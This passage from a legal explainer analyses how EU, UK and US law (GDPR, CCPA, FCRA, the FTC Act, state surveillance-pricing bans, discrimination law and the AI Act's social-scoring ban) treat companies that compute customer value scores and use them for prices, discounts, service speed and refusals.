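The score itself is easier to classify as personal data. If a company values an account at €335, that number is information about the account holder, even if it is a guess. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, because information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. A value score relates to the customer in all three ways.

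California reaches a similar result more directly. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) counts inferences as personal information when a company draws them from other personal information to build a profile of someone's preferences, behavior or other characteristics. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that customers who ask for their data are entitled to these inferences, including ones the company generated internally. The company doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, such as its algorithm. Since 2025, the act has also specified that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it.

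### Does anonymous training data escape regulation?

Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier argue that anonymization creates a gap in the law. In *AI models*, a heise online interview with both, Mühlhoff says that purpose limitation ends once a company anonymizes data or trains a model on anonymous data, and that there are then "no longer any regulations". Their example is a model that detects depression from a person's voice, which a hospital could build to help patients and an employer could later use to reject applicants.

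The claim is too broad for most customer scores. As long as a company uses pseudonyms to match messages to billing records, the messages are personal data for that company, so purpose limitation applies. EU regulators also treat anonymizing personal data as a use of it, so a company can't avoid the rules just by deleting the account numbers before training.

The law applies again when a company uses the model on someone, because the customer's data and the resulting score are both personal data. In their 2024 opinion, the regulators said explicitly that the law covers personal data a company processes with a model, even if the model itself is anonymous. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the Court of Justice held that data that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation gets the special protection for sensitive data. A prediction that a customer is pregnant or depressed might get it too,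 although the court has not settled how reliable such a prediction must be.

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier are largely right, however, about the stage between training and use. If a model is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't restrict selling it, copying it or adapting it for a new purpose. A customer who agreed that a phone company could study complaints to improve its service has no say when the company sells the resulting model to a lender. The people the lender scores do have rights against the lender, but each has to find out about the score and act individually.

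Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore want models to have a binding purpose. Ruschemeier argues that individual consent is the wrong tool, because one person's consent affects everyone the model will later score. The European Health Data Space, a system for sharing health data, sets a precedent by banning some secondary uses, including decisions on credit and insurance contracts. Most models trained on anonymous data are never used to rank people, and Ruschemeier admits that a general rule would be hard to justify, since lawmakers have to show a risk before restricting people's freedom and anonymous data isn't harmful in general.

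### What people can demand under the GDPR

People in the EU can ask for a copy of their personal data, which in principle includes their value score. Article 21 of the GDPR also gives them the right to object to profiling. If the company uses the score for direct marketing, it has to stop as soon as the customer objects. For other uses that rest on the company's legitimate interests, such as ordering a phone queue, the customer has to give reasons relating to their own situation. The company then has to stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the customer's interests, and wanting to answer profitable customers first seems unlikely to qualify.

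Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulators' guidance gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Making a customer wait ten more minutes on the phone would rarely qualify. A company can make a decision that does qualify if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

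Companies that computed scores used to be able to avoid the rules on automated decisions by saying that their clients made the decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, made that argument after a woman it had scored was refused a loan. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that computing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would have had no duty to explain the score, and the lender couldn't have explained it because it hadn't computed it.

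The court set out what an explanation requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment found she couldn't afford it. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. If a company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

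With some models that analyse messages, a bank that refused someone a loan because of their score would struggle to explain why. De Caigny and colleagues, for example, couldn't tell what their neural network had extracted from bank customers' messages.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would weaken Article 22 by letting companies rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. The UK has already relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits most significant automated decisions if people are told about them and can have a human reconsider them. The stricter rule now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data.

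### California's rules on automated decisions

Californians can ask a company for the personal information it holds about them, have it delete what it collected from them and stop it from selling their data, but they have no general right to object when a company profiles its own customers.

The state's privacy agency has added rules on automated decisions, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Companies that already use technology to make such decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply. They will have to notify people beforehand, explain on request how the technology reached its result and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. For example, a company need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

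The rules cover only "significant" decisions, which provide or deny someone financial or lending services, housing, education, work or health care. Refusing a checking account or an installment plan counts. Drafts of the rules also included insurance and essential goods such as groceries, but the agency removed both. The final rules exclude advertising too. They therefore don't cover most uses of a value score, such as deciding who gets a discount, a quick answer or a refund. Banks get a further exemption, because the CCPA doesn't apply to much of the customer data that a federal financial privacy law already covers.

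The rules also apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. A decision is exempt if an employee knows how to interpret the score, considers other information and has the authority to decide differently, but not if the employee just reads out the result.

### When a score is a consumer report

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) would give scored people stronger rights, but it covers only consumer reports. A consumer report has to meet three conditions:

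1. It comes from a consumer reporting agency, meaning a firm that regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers, for a fee or as part of a cooperative, in order to supply such reports to others.
2. It bears on someone's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life.
3. Someone uses it, expects to use it or collected the information to help decide whether a person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or certain other transactions that the person initiated.

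A value score that a shop computes from its own sales records doesn't meet the first condition, because the shop isn't supplying a report to anyone else. The act also excludes reports that contain only information about a company's own dealings with the customer. So a shop that refuses someone's orders because of a mistake in its own records doesn't owe them a notice or a correction under the FCRA.

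A bought score can meet the first condition, and almost any customer score meets the second, so disputes are usually about the third. A score that a lender buys to decide who gets a loan is a consumer report. One that a call center buys to decide whom to answer first probably isn't, because every caller is eligible to speak to an agent.

Scores for returns are harder to classify. In *Hayden v. The Retail Equation*, a proposed class action filed in California in 2020, shoppers alleged that retailers had shared their data without consent and that The Retail Equation had turned it into risk scores used to refuse returns. Much of the dispute concerned privacy and unfair competition, so the case gives little help in deciding when a score is a consumer report.

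There are good arguments on both sides about whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers return scores. When a shopper starts a return, the score helps the store decide whether to accept it, which looks like deciding eligibility for a transaction. Firms that advise shops whether to accept a check do much the same, and the FTC has treated them as consumer reporting agencies. Two such firms, Certegy in 2013 and TeleCheck in 2014, each paid $3.5 million to settle FCRA charges. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also included The Retail Equation in its list of consumer reporting companies, although a listing isn't a legal ruling.

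On the other hand, the shopper has already bought the product, so a return may fall under the store's refund policy rather than count as a new transaction. A vendor that analyzes each store's records separately and reports only to that store can also argue that it is processing the store's data, not compiling reports on consumers. That argument is much weaker if the vendor combines records from several stores.

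Removing names doesn't necessarily take a score outside the FCRA. In its 2016 report *Big Data: A Tool for Inclusion or Exclusion?*, the FTC said it would treat a report prepared about particular consumers to decide their eligibility as a consumer report, even if the identifying information had been removed.

If a score is a consumer report, the consumer reporting agency has to follow reasonable procedures to keep its information accurate. A company that refuses someone because of the report has to tell them and name the agency, and the person can then see their file and dispute mistakes. However, the agency doesn't generally have to include risk scores in the file, so customers may be able to correct the data without seeing their score.

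According to JD Supra's summary, the 2019 #REPRESENT petition instead asked the FTC to treat secret scores as unfair and deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act, and didn't challenge their use in credit decisions. Section 5 can apply whether or not a score is a consumer report, but only the FTC can enforce it, so customers can't sue under it.

### A phone company's chat logs

Suppose a phone company with customers in Munich and Los Angeles sends a vendor two years of chat logs, with random codes in place of names, to train a model and score each customer.

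For the Los Angeles customers, the wiretap claim depends on when the vendor gets the messages. If it receives the logs only after the chats end, it isn't reading them in transit. If its software reads the chats live and the vendor could use them to improve its own products, a court applying the capability test may treat the vendor as an outsider that needs the customers' consent. The exemption for phone companies might protect this vendor, as it did Google in 2024. But that ruling was about helping agents answer customers, and another judge might not accept that ranking customers is part of operating a phone service.

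For the Munich customers, the company needs a legal basis for the training. It also has to have told them about the training or show that the training is compatible with the reason they were chatting. After *EDPS v SRB*, it also has to tell them that the vendor will receive their messages, even if the vendor can't identify them.

The coded logs remain personal data for the phone company. They may not be personal data for the vendor, but that is doubtful if customers mentioned their street, employer or family in the chats. Once the company matches the scores to accounts, they are personal data in Munich and personal information in Los Angeles. What customers can do about the scores depends on how the company uses them.

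| Use of the score | Munich | Los Angeles | Consumer report under the FCRA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering the phone queue | Customer can object, and the company needs compelling grounds to continue | No right to opt out | Almost certainly not |
| Choosing who gets marketing offers | Company has to stop if the customer objects | No right to opt out of the ranking | Almost certainly not |
| Refusing a phone on an installment plan, with no human involved | Limits on automated decisions, with a right to an explanation | Notice, explanation, and an opt-out or human appeal, by January 2027 | Probably, if the vendor counts as a consumer reporting agency |

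A customer in Munich who objects to marketing may also stop getting discounts. In Los Angeles, a customer who suspects that a low score is keeping them on hold can ask the company what it has inferred about them, but even if the answer confirms the suspicion, the company can keep answering other people first.

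## The law on treating customers differently

Few laws restrict how a company can use a value score it has lawfully computed, and most of the newest ones concern prices. Lawmakers have paid much less attention to who gets a discount, who waits on hold and whose return a shop refuses.

### Unfairness and deception under the FTC Act

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in most US industries. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and the misleading part is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. Leaving out a fact can also be deceptive.

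A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh it.

Suppose a shop secretly charges 10,000 customers $8 extra for headphones because it predicts they won't compare prices. The FTC can count small harms to many people as a substantial injury, and here they add up to $80,000. Customers can't avoid a markup they don't know about. Even if the shop uses the money to give other customers a discount, it could do that openly.

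The same tests are harder to apply to a phone queue. If a recording promises to answer calls in the order they arrive, but software puts customers with high scores first, the promise is false. It could be deceptive if it keeps people on the line who would otherwise hang up and use the website. A company that promises nothing is in a stronger position, because the FTC would probably have to show that the extra waiting was a substantial injury. The FTC does not appear to have brought such a case.

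Section 5 also exempts banks, airlines and phone companies, at least for their banking, airline and phone services. Much of the evidence of service tiering comes from these industries. Other regulators enforce similar bans on unfair and deceptive conduct in these industries, but the FTC's policies don't bind those regulators.

### The FTC's draft policy on personalized prices

On August 19, 2026, the FTC published a draft policy on how Section 5 applies to personalized pricing. The commissioners approved it 2–0 and accepted comments until September 25, according to *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

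According to the *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), people expect an insurer or a lender to set a price for them individually, but they expect a shop or a retailer's website to charge them the same price as anyone else at that place and time. A company that personalizes prices where customers don't expect it should therefore tell them clearly, and failing to do so is likely to be unfair or deceptive.

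The notice should explain that the price is personalized, on what basis, and with what types of data. Calling a price "specially selected" would probably mislead people because it leaves out too much. It would probably be enough to explain that the price reflects how much the shop thinks the customer will pay, judging by earlier purchases through the same account, if that is accurate and complete. A customer who reads this can correct a mistake in the data, log out or shop elsewhere.

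The FTC gives seven examples of undisclosed pricing that would raise concerns:

- A food delivery company charges more to people who seem less able to leave home.
- A grocery chain charges more for milk when several children live in the household.
- A hotel charges more to someone who seems to be traveling to a funeral.
- A rideshare company charges more to users who don't have a competitor's app on their phone.
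- A rideshare company charges more for a trip to a medical facility when the passenger seems to have a life-threatening condition.
- A retailer charges a recent crime victim more for home-security cameras.
- A retailer's website charges more to people who are already inside its shop or in the parking lot.

In most of these examples, the company has found a reason why the customer needs the product or is unlikely to look elsewhere. A value score can contain the same information, since customers who don't compare prices tend to be profitable. A shop that secretly raised prices for high scorers would therefore probably face the same objection. But all seven examples are about price, not slower service or refused returns.

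The draft covers discounts if the company misdescribes them. For example, customers might think they are getting a reward for past purchases when the company has raised their price because of their income. Companies may also violate Section 5 if they collect or use personal data for pricing without adequate notice or consent, so a shop that mined complaints to set prices could violate it in this way too.

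The FTC acknowledges that Congress has not given it the power to ban personalized pricing outright, and it takes no position on whether the practice can be unfair when companies fully disclose it. The policy would not bind the courts, and the FTC would still have to prove in each case that a company had broken an existing law.

A duty based on expectations can also weaken over time. If most shops personalized their prices and everyone knew it, customers would no longer assume they were seeing the same prices as their neighbors. It would then be harder to argue that a shop had misled them by not telling them about it.

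The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December 2026. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* that the agency can sue without one because Section 5 already applies.

### Objections to the draft

Consumer groups mostly objected that the draft relied too heavily on disclosure. Truth in Advertising's *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026) announced a joint comment with other advocates. The draft leaves open whether the practice itself is unfair, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, joined consumer organizations in urging the FTC to treat it as unfair. The Center for American Progress's *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* calls for more control for consumers and limits on how companies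 can use the data.

*FTC proposes enforcement policy on personalized pricing tools*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports two early reactions to the draft policy. Nidhi Hegde of the American Economic Liberties Project called it "two years too late and not nearly enough". Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports found it encouraging, but said shoppers shouldn't have to read detailed disclosures on each item to avoid a higher price.

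Critics of regulation also dislike the prospect of so many notices. Truth on the Market's *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026) calls the draft "one-size-fits-all guidance". Those who would ban the practice and those who would leave it alone agree that someone who buys 40 groceries online is unlikely to read 40 explanations.

### State and city bans

States have moved faster than the federal government. Consumer Reports (2026) counted two state bills related to surveillance pricing in 2024, 13 in 2025 and more than 40 in 2026.

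Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey enacted bans on personalized pricing in 2026. New Jersey's covers groceries, according to a Consumer Reports statement, and lets individuals sue. Maryland's is also aimed at grocery sales. A ban on personalized grocery prices doesn't protect people buying other goods, such as phones or sofas.

Smalley (2026) reports in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* that Seattle became the first US city to ban surveillance pricing when its law was signed in October. California lawmakers also considered a ban, but EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* does not list the state among the places that had one by November 12. California's two-year legislative session has since ended, so supporters will need a new bill.

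Since November 2025, New York State has required any company that sets a price with an algorithm using a customer's personal data to display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". According to the National Law Review, the attorney general must give a company the chance to fix a violation before seeking a penalty of up to $1,000. The law exempts many financial companies, as well as discounts for existing subscribers.

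The notice doesn't tell customers which data the company used or whether their price is higher or lower than other people's. Two customers who pay $80 and $100 for the same jacket would see the same notice.

### New York's two bills

In June 2026, the state legislature voted to replace the disclosure law with a ban, the One Fair Price Act. Smalley reported on November 13 that Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it, and that advocates feared she might weaken it even if she did. On November 19, business groups were still pressing for a veto and the attorney general's office was arguing against them (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). If Hochul vetoes the bill, the disclosure law stays in force.

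The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines surveillance pricing as using an algorithm and personal data, even for only part of the calculation, to offer customers different prices for the same thing. Personal data includes anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device. A shop that knows a customer only by a cookie would therefore have to comply, even if it had deleted the customer's name.

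The bill still allows several kinds of discount:

- A company can give discounts to members of a loyalty program that they chose to join. It can divide them into tiers by purchase history, provided it discloses the tiers and doesn't combine that history with other personal data.
- It can give discounts to broad groups, such as veterans, teachers or seniors, if customers identify themselves as members.
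- It can base a discount on what someone has bought from it, how often they buy and what they have returned, provided it discloses this and uses no other data about them.

Marketplaces that host other sellers face additional limits. In every case, the company must give the discount to everyone who meets its disclosed conditions.

Under these exceptions, a shop might be able to base a discount on a value score computed from purchase history alone, provided it disclosed the conditions. A court would have to decide whether a forecast based partly on other customers' behavior still relies "solely" on this customer's purchases. The discount would no longer qualify if the shop added a churn estimate from the customer's emails.

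The bill also seems to cover some perks that companies don't think of as prices. If a company uses software to give high scorers a $600 phone for free, customers are paying different prices for the same phone. The same reasoning could apply to a bank that waives a $20 fee only for its most profitable customers. The bill would replace the current exemption for financial companies with a narrower one for decisions about creditworthiness. Companies regulated under insurance law would remain exempt.

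However, it allows selective marketing. A company could choose whom to tell about a sale to attract or win back customers, as long as the discount is generally available. A loyal customer who isn't emailed about the sale could also get the lower price, but may not find out about it.

The attorney general could seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, and courts could order refunds. The law would take effect 180 days after it was enacted.

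New York City's council passed a similar bill by 44 votes to 5 on November 12, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 891* (2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani celebrated its passage but had neither signed nor vetoed it as of early December. A city bill becomes law after 30 days if the mayor does neither.

The city bill also uses the definition based on algorithms and personal data, and applies online and in shops. Loyalty programs could still have tiers if customers opt in and the tiers depend on purchase history alone. Customers would be able to ask what data a company used to set their price. The city could fine a company up to $1,000 per transaction (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*), so 10,000 unlawful sales could cost it up to $10 million.

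Neither bill would stop a company from answering low scorers more slowly, because both define the offense as charging different prices for the same goods or services. Two customers who each pay $50 a month are paying the same price, even if one waits two minutes for help and the other waits 25. An economist might say that the second customer gets less for the money.

### Disclosure or prohibition

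Supporters of a ban argue that disclosure leaves customers to protect themselves. EPIC (2026) told the New York City Council that using people's personal information to set prices is unfair in itself. EPIC calls New York State's disclosure law a good first step but expects a ban to protect people much more effectively (*New York becomes third state to pass surveillance pricing ban*).

George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Smalley that shoppers have traditionally had the advantage of being "essentially anonymous when the price is set". A shop assistant who doesn't know whether a customer is desperate has to offer them the same price as everyone else.

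Business groups argue that a ban would mostly eliminate discounts. The Business Council of New York State (2026) gives the example of a shopper who leaves a winter coat in an online cart and gets an extra 10% off the next week. It argues that an earlier version of the state bill would have banned this discount, because an algorithm uses the shopper's browsing history to offer a lower price to that shopper alone. The later version would also ban the discount if only that shopper could get it, but the shop could still remind them of a sale open to everyone.

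In its *Partnership testimony on surveillance pricing*, the Partnership for New York City adds that companies might drop even lawful discounts to avoid legal risk, and that small businesses would have particular trouble. NetChoice (2026), which represents technology companies, objects to the city bill's broad definition and to having different rules in each city.

Whether a ban on targeted discounts helps customers depends on what the shop does instead. In the earlier coupon example, the shop earns $40 on an order at full price and $15 with a $25 coupon. The loyal customer has a 90% chance of buying at full price, and the coupon raises the occasional customer's chance from 10% to 40%.

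If the shop has one customer of each type and has to treat them alike, it expects to earn $40 without coupons and at most $21 with them. It will stop offering the coupon, so the occasional customer loses a discount without any benefit to the loyal customer. But with 20 occasional customers for every loyal one, the shop would earn up to $135 by giving everybody a coupon and $116 by giving nobody one. It might then cut the price for everybody, which would save the loyal customer $25.

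The business groups are therefore right that a ban can make some customers pay more, but they overstate how many discounts the state bill would end. This shop could still send coupons to people who buy rarely, because the bill allows discounts based on how often someone buys. The shop would have to disclose the rule, and some loyal customers might buy less often to get the coupon.

Disclosure leaves useful discounts in place, and it helps customers most when they can act on what they learn. In Bonatti and Cisternas's model, just knowing that a hidden score exists can leave customers worse off. New York's current notice reveals only that the data exists. The FTC's version would reveal more, but it wouldn't require a company to show customers their score or what other people pay.

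A ban doesn't depend on customers reading anything, but someone still has to detect violations. An investigator who finds two prices for one product has to show that personal data caused the difference, and neither the Home Depot test nor the Instacart test showed this. Lawmakers have acted on limited evidence. The New York City Council cited a report that Target's app showed a television at $499 or $599 depending on where the shopper was standing. The report gives good reason to object to pricing by location, but it doesn't show that Target used a value score.

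Since 2022, the EU has required companies that sell online or by phone to tell consumers when they use automated decision-making to personalize a price. The rule doesn't require them to explain how the personalization works, though data protection law may require more. Britain has banned one kind of price difference, the loyalty penalty in home and motor insurance, and otherwise relies on general consumer law.

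### Discrimination law in the United States

Discrimination law covers more kinds of treatment than pricing law does, but only when the treatment is connected to a protected trait. A customer treated worse only for being unprofitable therefore has no discrimination claim.

Lenders face the broadest rules. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination by race, sex, age and several other traits in every aspect of a credit transaction, including how a lender treats existing borrowers. A bank that deliberately answered Hispanic cardholders last could violate the act, even if it charged all cardholders the same interest rate. A lender that refuses credit also has to give specific reasons.

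For decades, regulators also applied the act to disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ended this with a rule that it finalized in April 2026 and put into effect in July. The bureau now interprets the act as covering only intentional discrimination, which can include deliberately using a neutral-looking input as a proxy for a protected trait. A lender that never meant to disadvantage anyone therefore has much less reason to look for a fairer model. Some state laws still cover disparate impact in lending, and a future bureau or a court could read the federal act differently.

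Outside credit and housing, federal law protects customers less consistently. Section 1981, an 1866 civil rights law, bans racial discrimination in contracts, including the benefits that come with them, so it can apply to how a shop serves customers or to its refusal to sell to them. But the customer has to prove that the discrimination was intentional. In a 2020 case against Comcast, the Supreme Court held that they also have to show that they would have got the contract if not for their race. A customer who knows only that they waited a long time would struggle to prove either.

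Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers places such as hotels, restaurants and theaters, but not most shops, and it doesn't prohibit sex discrimination. California's Unruh Act applies to all kinds of businesses and protects more traits, though it also generally requires intentional discrimination. In 1991, the California Supreme Court rejected a claim against landlords who required tenants to have a minimum income, partly because the act doesn't prohibit treating people differently because they are poor.

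Disability law is an exception to the focus on intent. The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts criteria that tend to screen out disabled customers, and business practices that have a discriminatory effect. For example, a deaf customer might phone through a relay service that makes each call take three times as long. The model counts the extra minutes as a cost, and the customer's score falls. If the company then gives the customer worse service, the customer may have a claim even though nobody at the company knew they were deaf.

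New Jersey goes further for other groups. Rules it adopted in December 2025 apply the disparate impact standard to lending, contracts and businesses open to the public. A ranking that gave one ethnic group much slower service might have to be justified there, even if the company never recorded anyone's ethnicity.

A broad Colorado act passed in 2024 would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination when AI helped make important decisions, such as those on loans, jobs, housing and insurance. Lawmakers postponed the act and then replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. The new version, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, drops the duty of care and relies mainly on notices, explanations, corrections and human review. Like the 2024 act, it was not written to govern how companies order phone queues or hand out coupons.

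### Discrimination law in Britain and the EU

British and EU law give customers a better chance of challenging discrimination that a company did not intend. Britain's Equality Act 2010 applies to anyone who provides a service to the public and covers the quality of the service as well as refusals to provide it. It bans indirect discrimination, meaning a practice that applies to everyone but puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, unless the company can show that the practice is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim.

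This could help the customers in the earlier example who rank lower because nobody on the staff speaks their language. If most of them share an ethnic or national origin, they could argue that the ranking is indirect discrimination. The company would probably reply that it has to control its costs. Courts have held that saving money alone isn't a sufficient justification, so the company would also need to explain why it couldn't reasonably hire someone who speaks the language.

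EU law bans indirect discrimination in goods and services by race, ethnic origin and sex. For age and disability, customers depend mostly on national laws, which vary. In any EU country, before bringing a claim, a customer has to learn that there is a ranking and that it affects one group more than another.

### The EU's ban on social scoring

The EU's AI Act bans some forms of "social scoring", and the ban has applied to companies as well as governments since February 2025. It covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behavior or personal characteristics. The resulting score must also lead to at least one of two kinds of bad treatment:

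- The treatment happens in a social context unrelated to the one where the data came from.
- The treatment is unjustified or out of proportion to the person's behavior.

A value score can meet the first part of the definition because it often summarizes years of a customer's behavior. Whether the ban applies then depends on where the data came from and what the company does with the score.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which don't bind the courts, include an example close to an ordinary reward scheme. An online shopping platform uses AI to identify customers who buy a lot and return little, and offers them a faster returns process or refunds without sending the product back. The Commission considers this acceptable because the reward is proportionate and everyone else can still use the standard process.

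It treats a different example as prohibited, in which an insurer obtains information about people's spending from a bank and uses AI to decide whether to refuse them life insurance or charge them more, although the information has nothing to do with their eligibility.

A phone company that orders its queue by its customers' bills and calls is closer to the shopping platform. The data comes from the same customer relationship, and a wait of a few extra minutes is unlikely to count as disproportionate. The company would have a weaker case if it bought records of people's rent arrears or dating habits to decide whom to answer. Its case would also be weaker if low scorers could never reach an agent, since the Commission's example depends on everyone keeping access to the standard service.

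### Is slower service for low scorers legal?

None of the laws described here bans a company from serving customers more slowly just because it expects to earn less from them. The pricing laws don't cover slower service, and the FTC's draft doesn't mention it. Discrimination law applies only if the slower service is connected to a protected trait, and the EU's ban on social scoring covers only unusual cases. EU customers can still object to the profiling under data protection law.

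An older US law, the Communications Act, comes closest. Since 1934, it has banned phone carriers from unreasonable discrimination in their charges, practices and services. This could in principle cover a carrier that kept some customers waiting. But the law allows reasonable differences, and regulators have interpreted it leniently in competitive markets. In *Orloff v. FCC* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld a decision that a mobile carrier could give better deals to customers who haggled, because anyone who disliked its terms could switch to a competitor. A carrier could use the same argument to defend keeping some customers waiting on the phone.

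The table shows which uses of a value score each law reaches. "No" means that the law doesn't restrict that use in itself.

| Law | Price | Offer or discount | Slower or worse service | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, Section 5 | If customers don't expect personalized prices and the company doesn't disclose them | If misleading | If the company misleads customers about it; otherwise untested | If misleading; otherwise largely untested |
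| Maryland, Connecticut, New Jersey and Seattle bans | Yes, but only groceries in some places | Depends on each law's exceptions | No | No |
| New York State's disclosure law | Notice required | Notice required if it personalizes the price | No | No |
| New York State and City bills (not in force) | Yes | Yes, with exceptions such as loyalty tiers | No | No |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Intentional discrimination in credit | Intentional discrimination in credit | Intentional discrimination in credit | Intentional discrimination in credit, and reasons required |
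| Other US discrimination laws | Mostly intentional discrimination | Mostly intentional discrimination | Mostly intentional discrimination, but also some effects on disabled customers | Mostly intentional discrimination, but also some effects on disabled customers |
| Colorado's AI law (from 2027) | Possibly, for important services such as loans | No | No | Yes, for important services such as loans |
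| Communications Act (phone carriers) | If unreasonable | If unreasonable | If unreasonable | If unreasonable |
| UK and EU discrimination law | If it disadvantages a protected group without justification | Same | Same | Same |
| EU rule on personalized prices | Notice required for online and phone sales | Notice required if it personalizes the price | No | No |
| EU AI Act, social scoring | If the data is from an unrelated context or the treatment is disproportionate | Same, if missing the offer counts as bad treatment | Same as for price | Same as for price |
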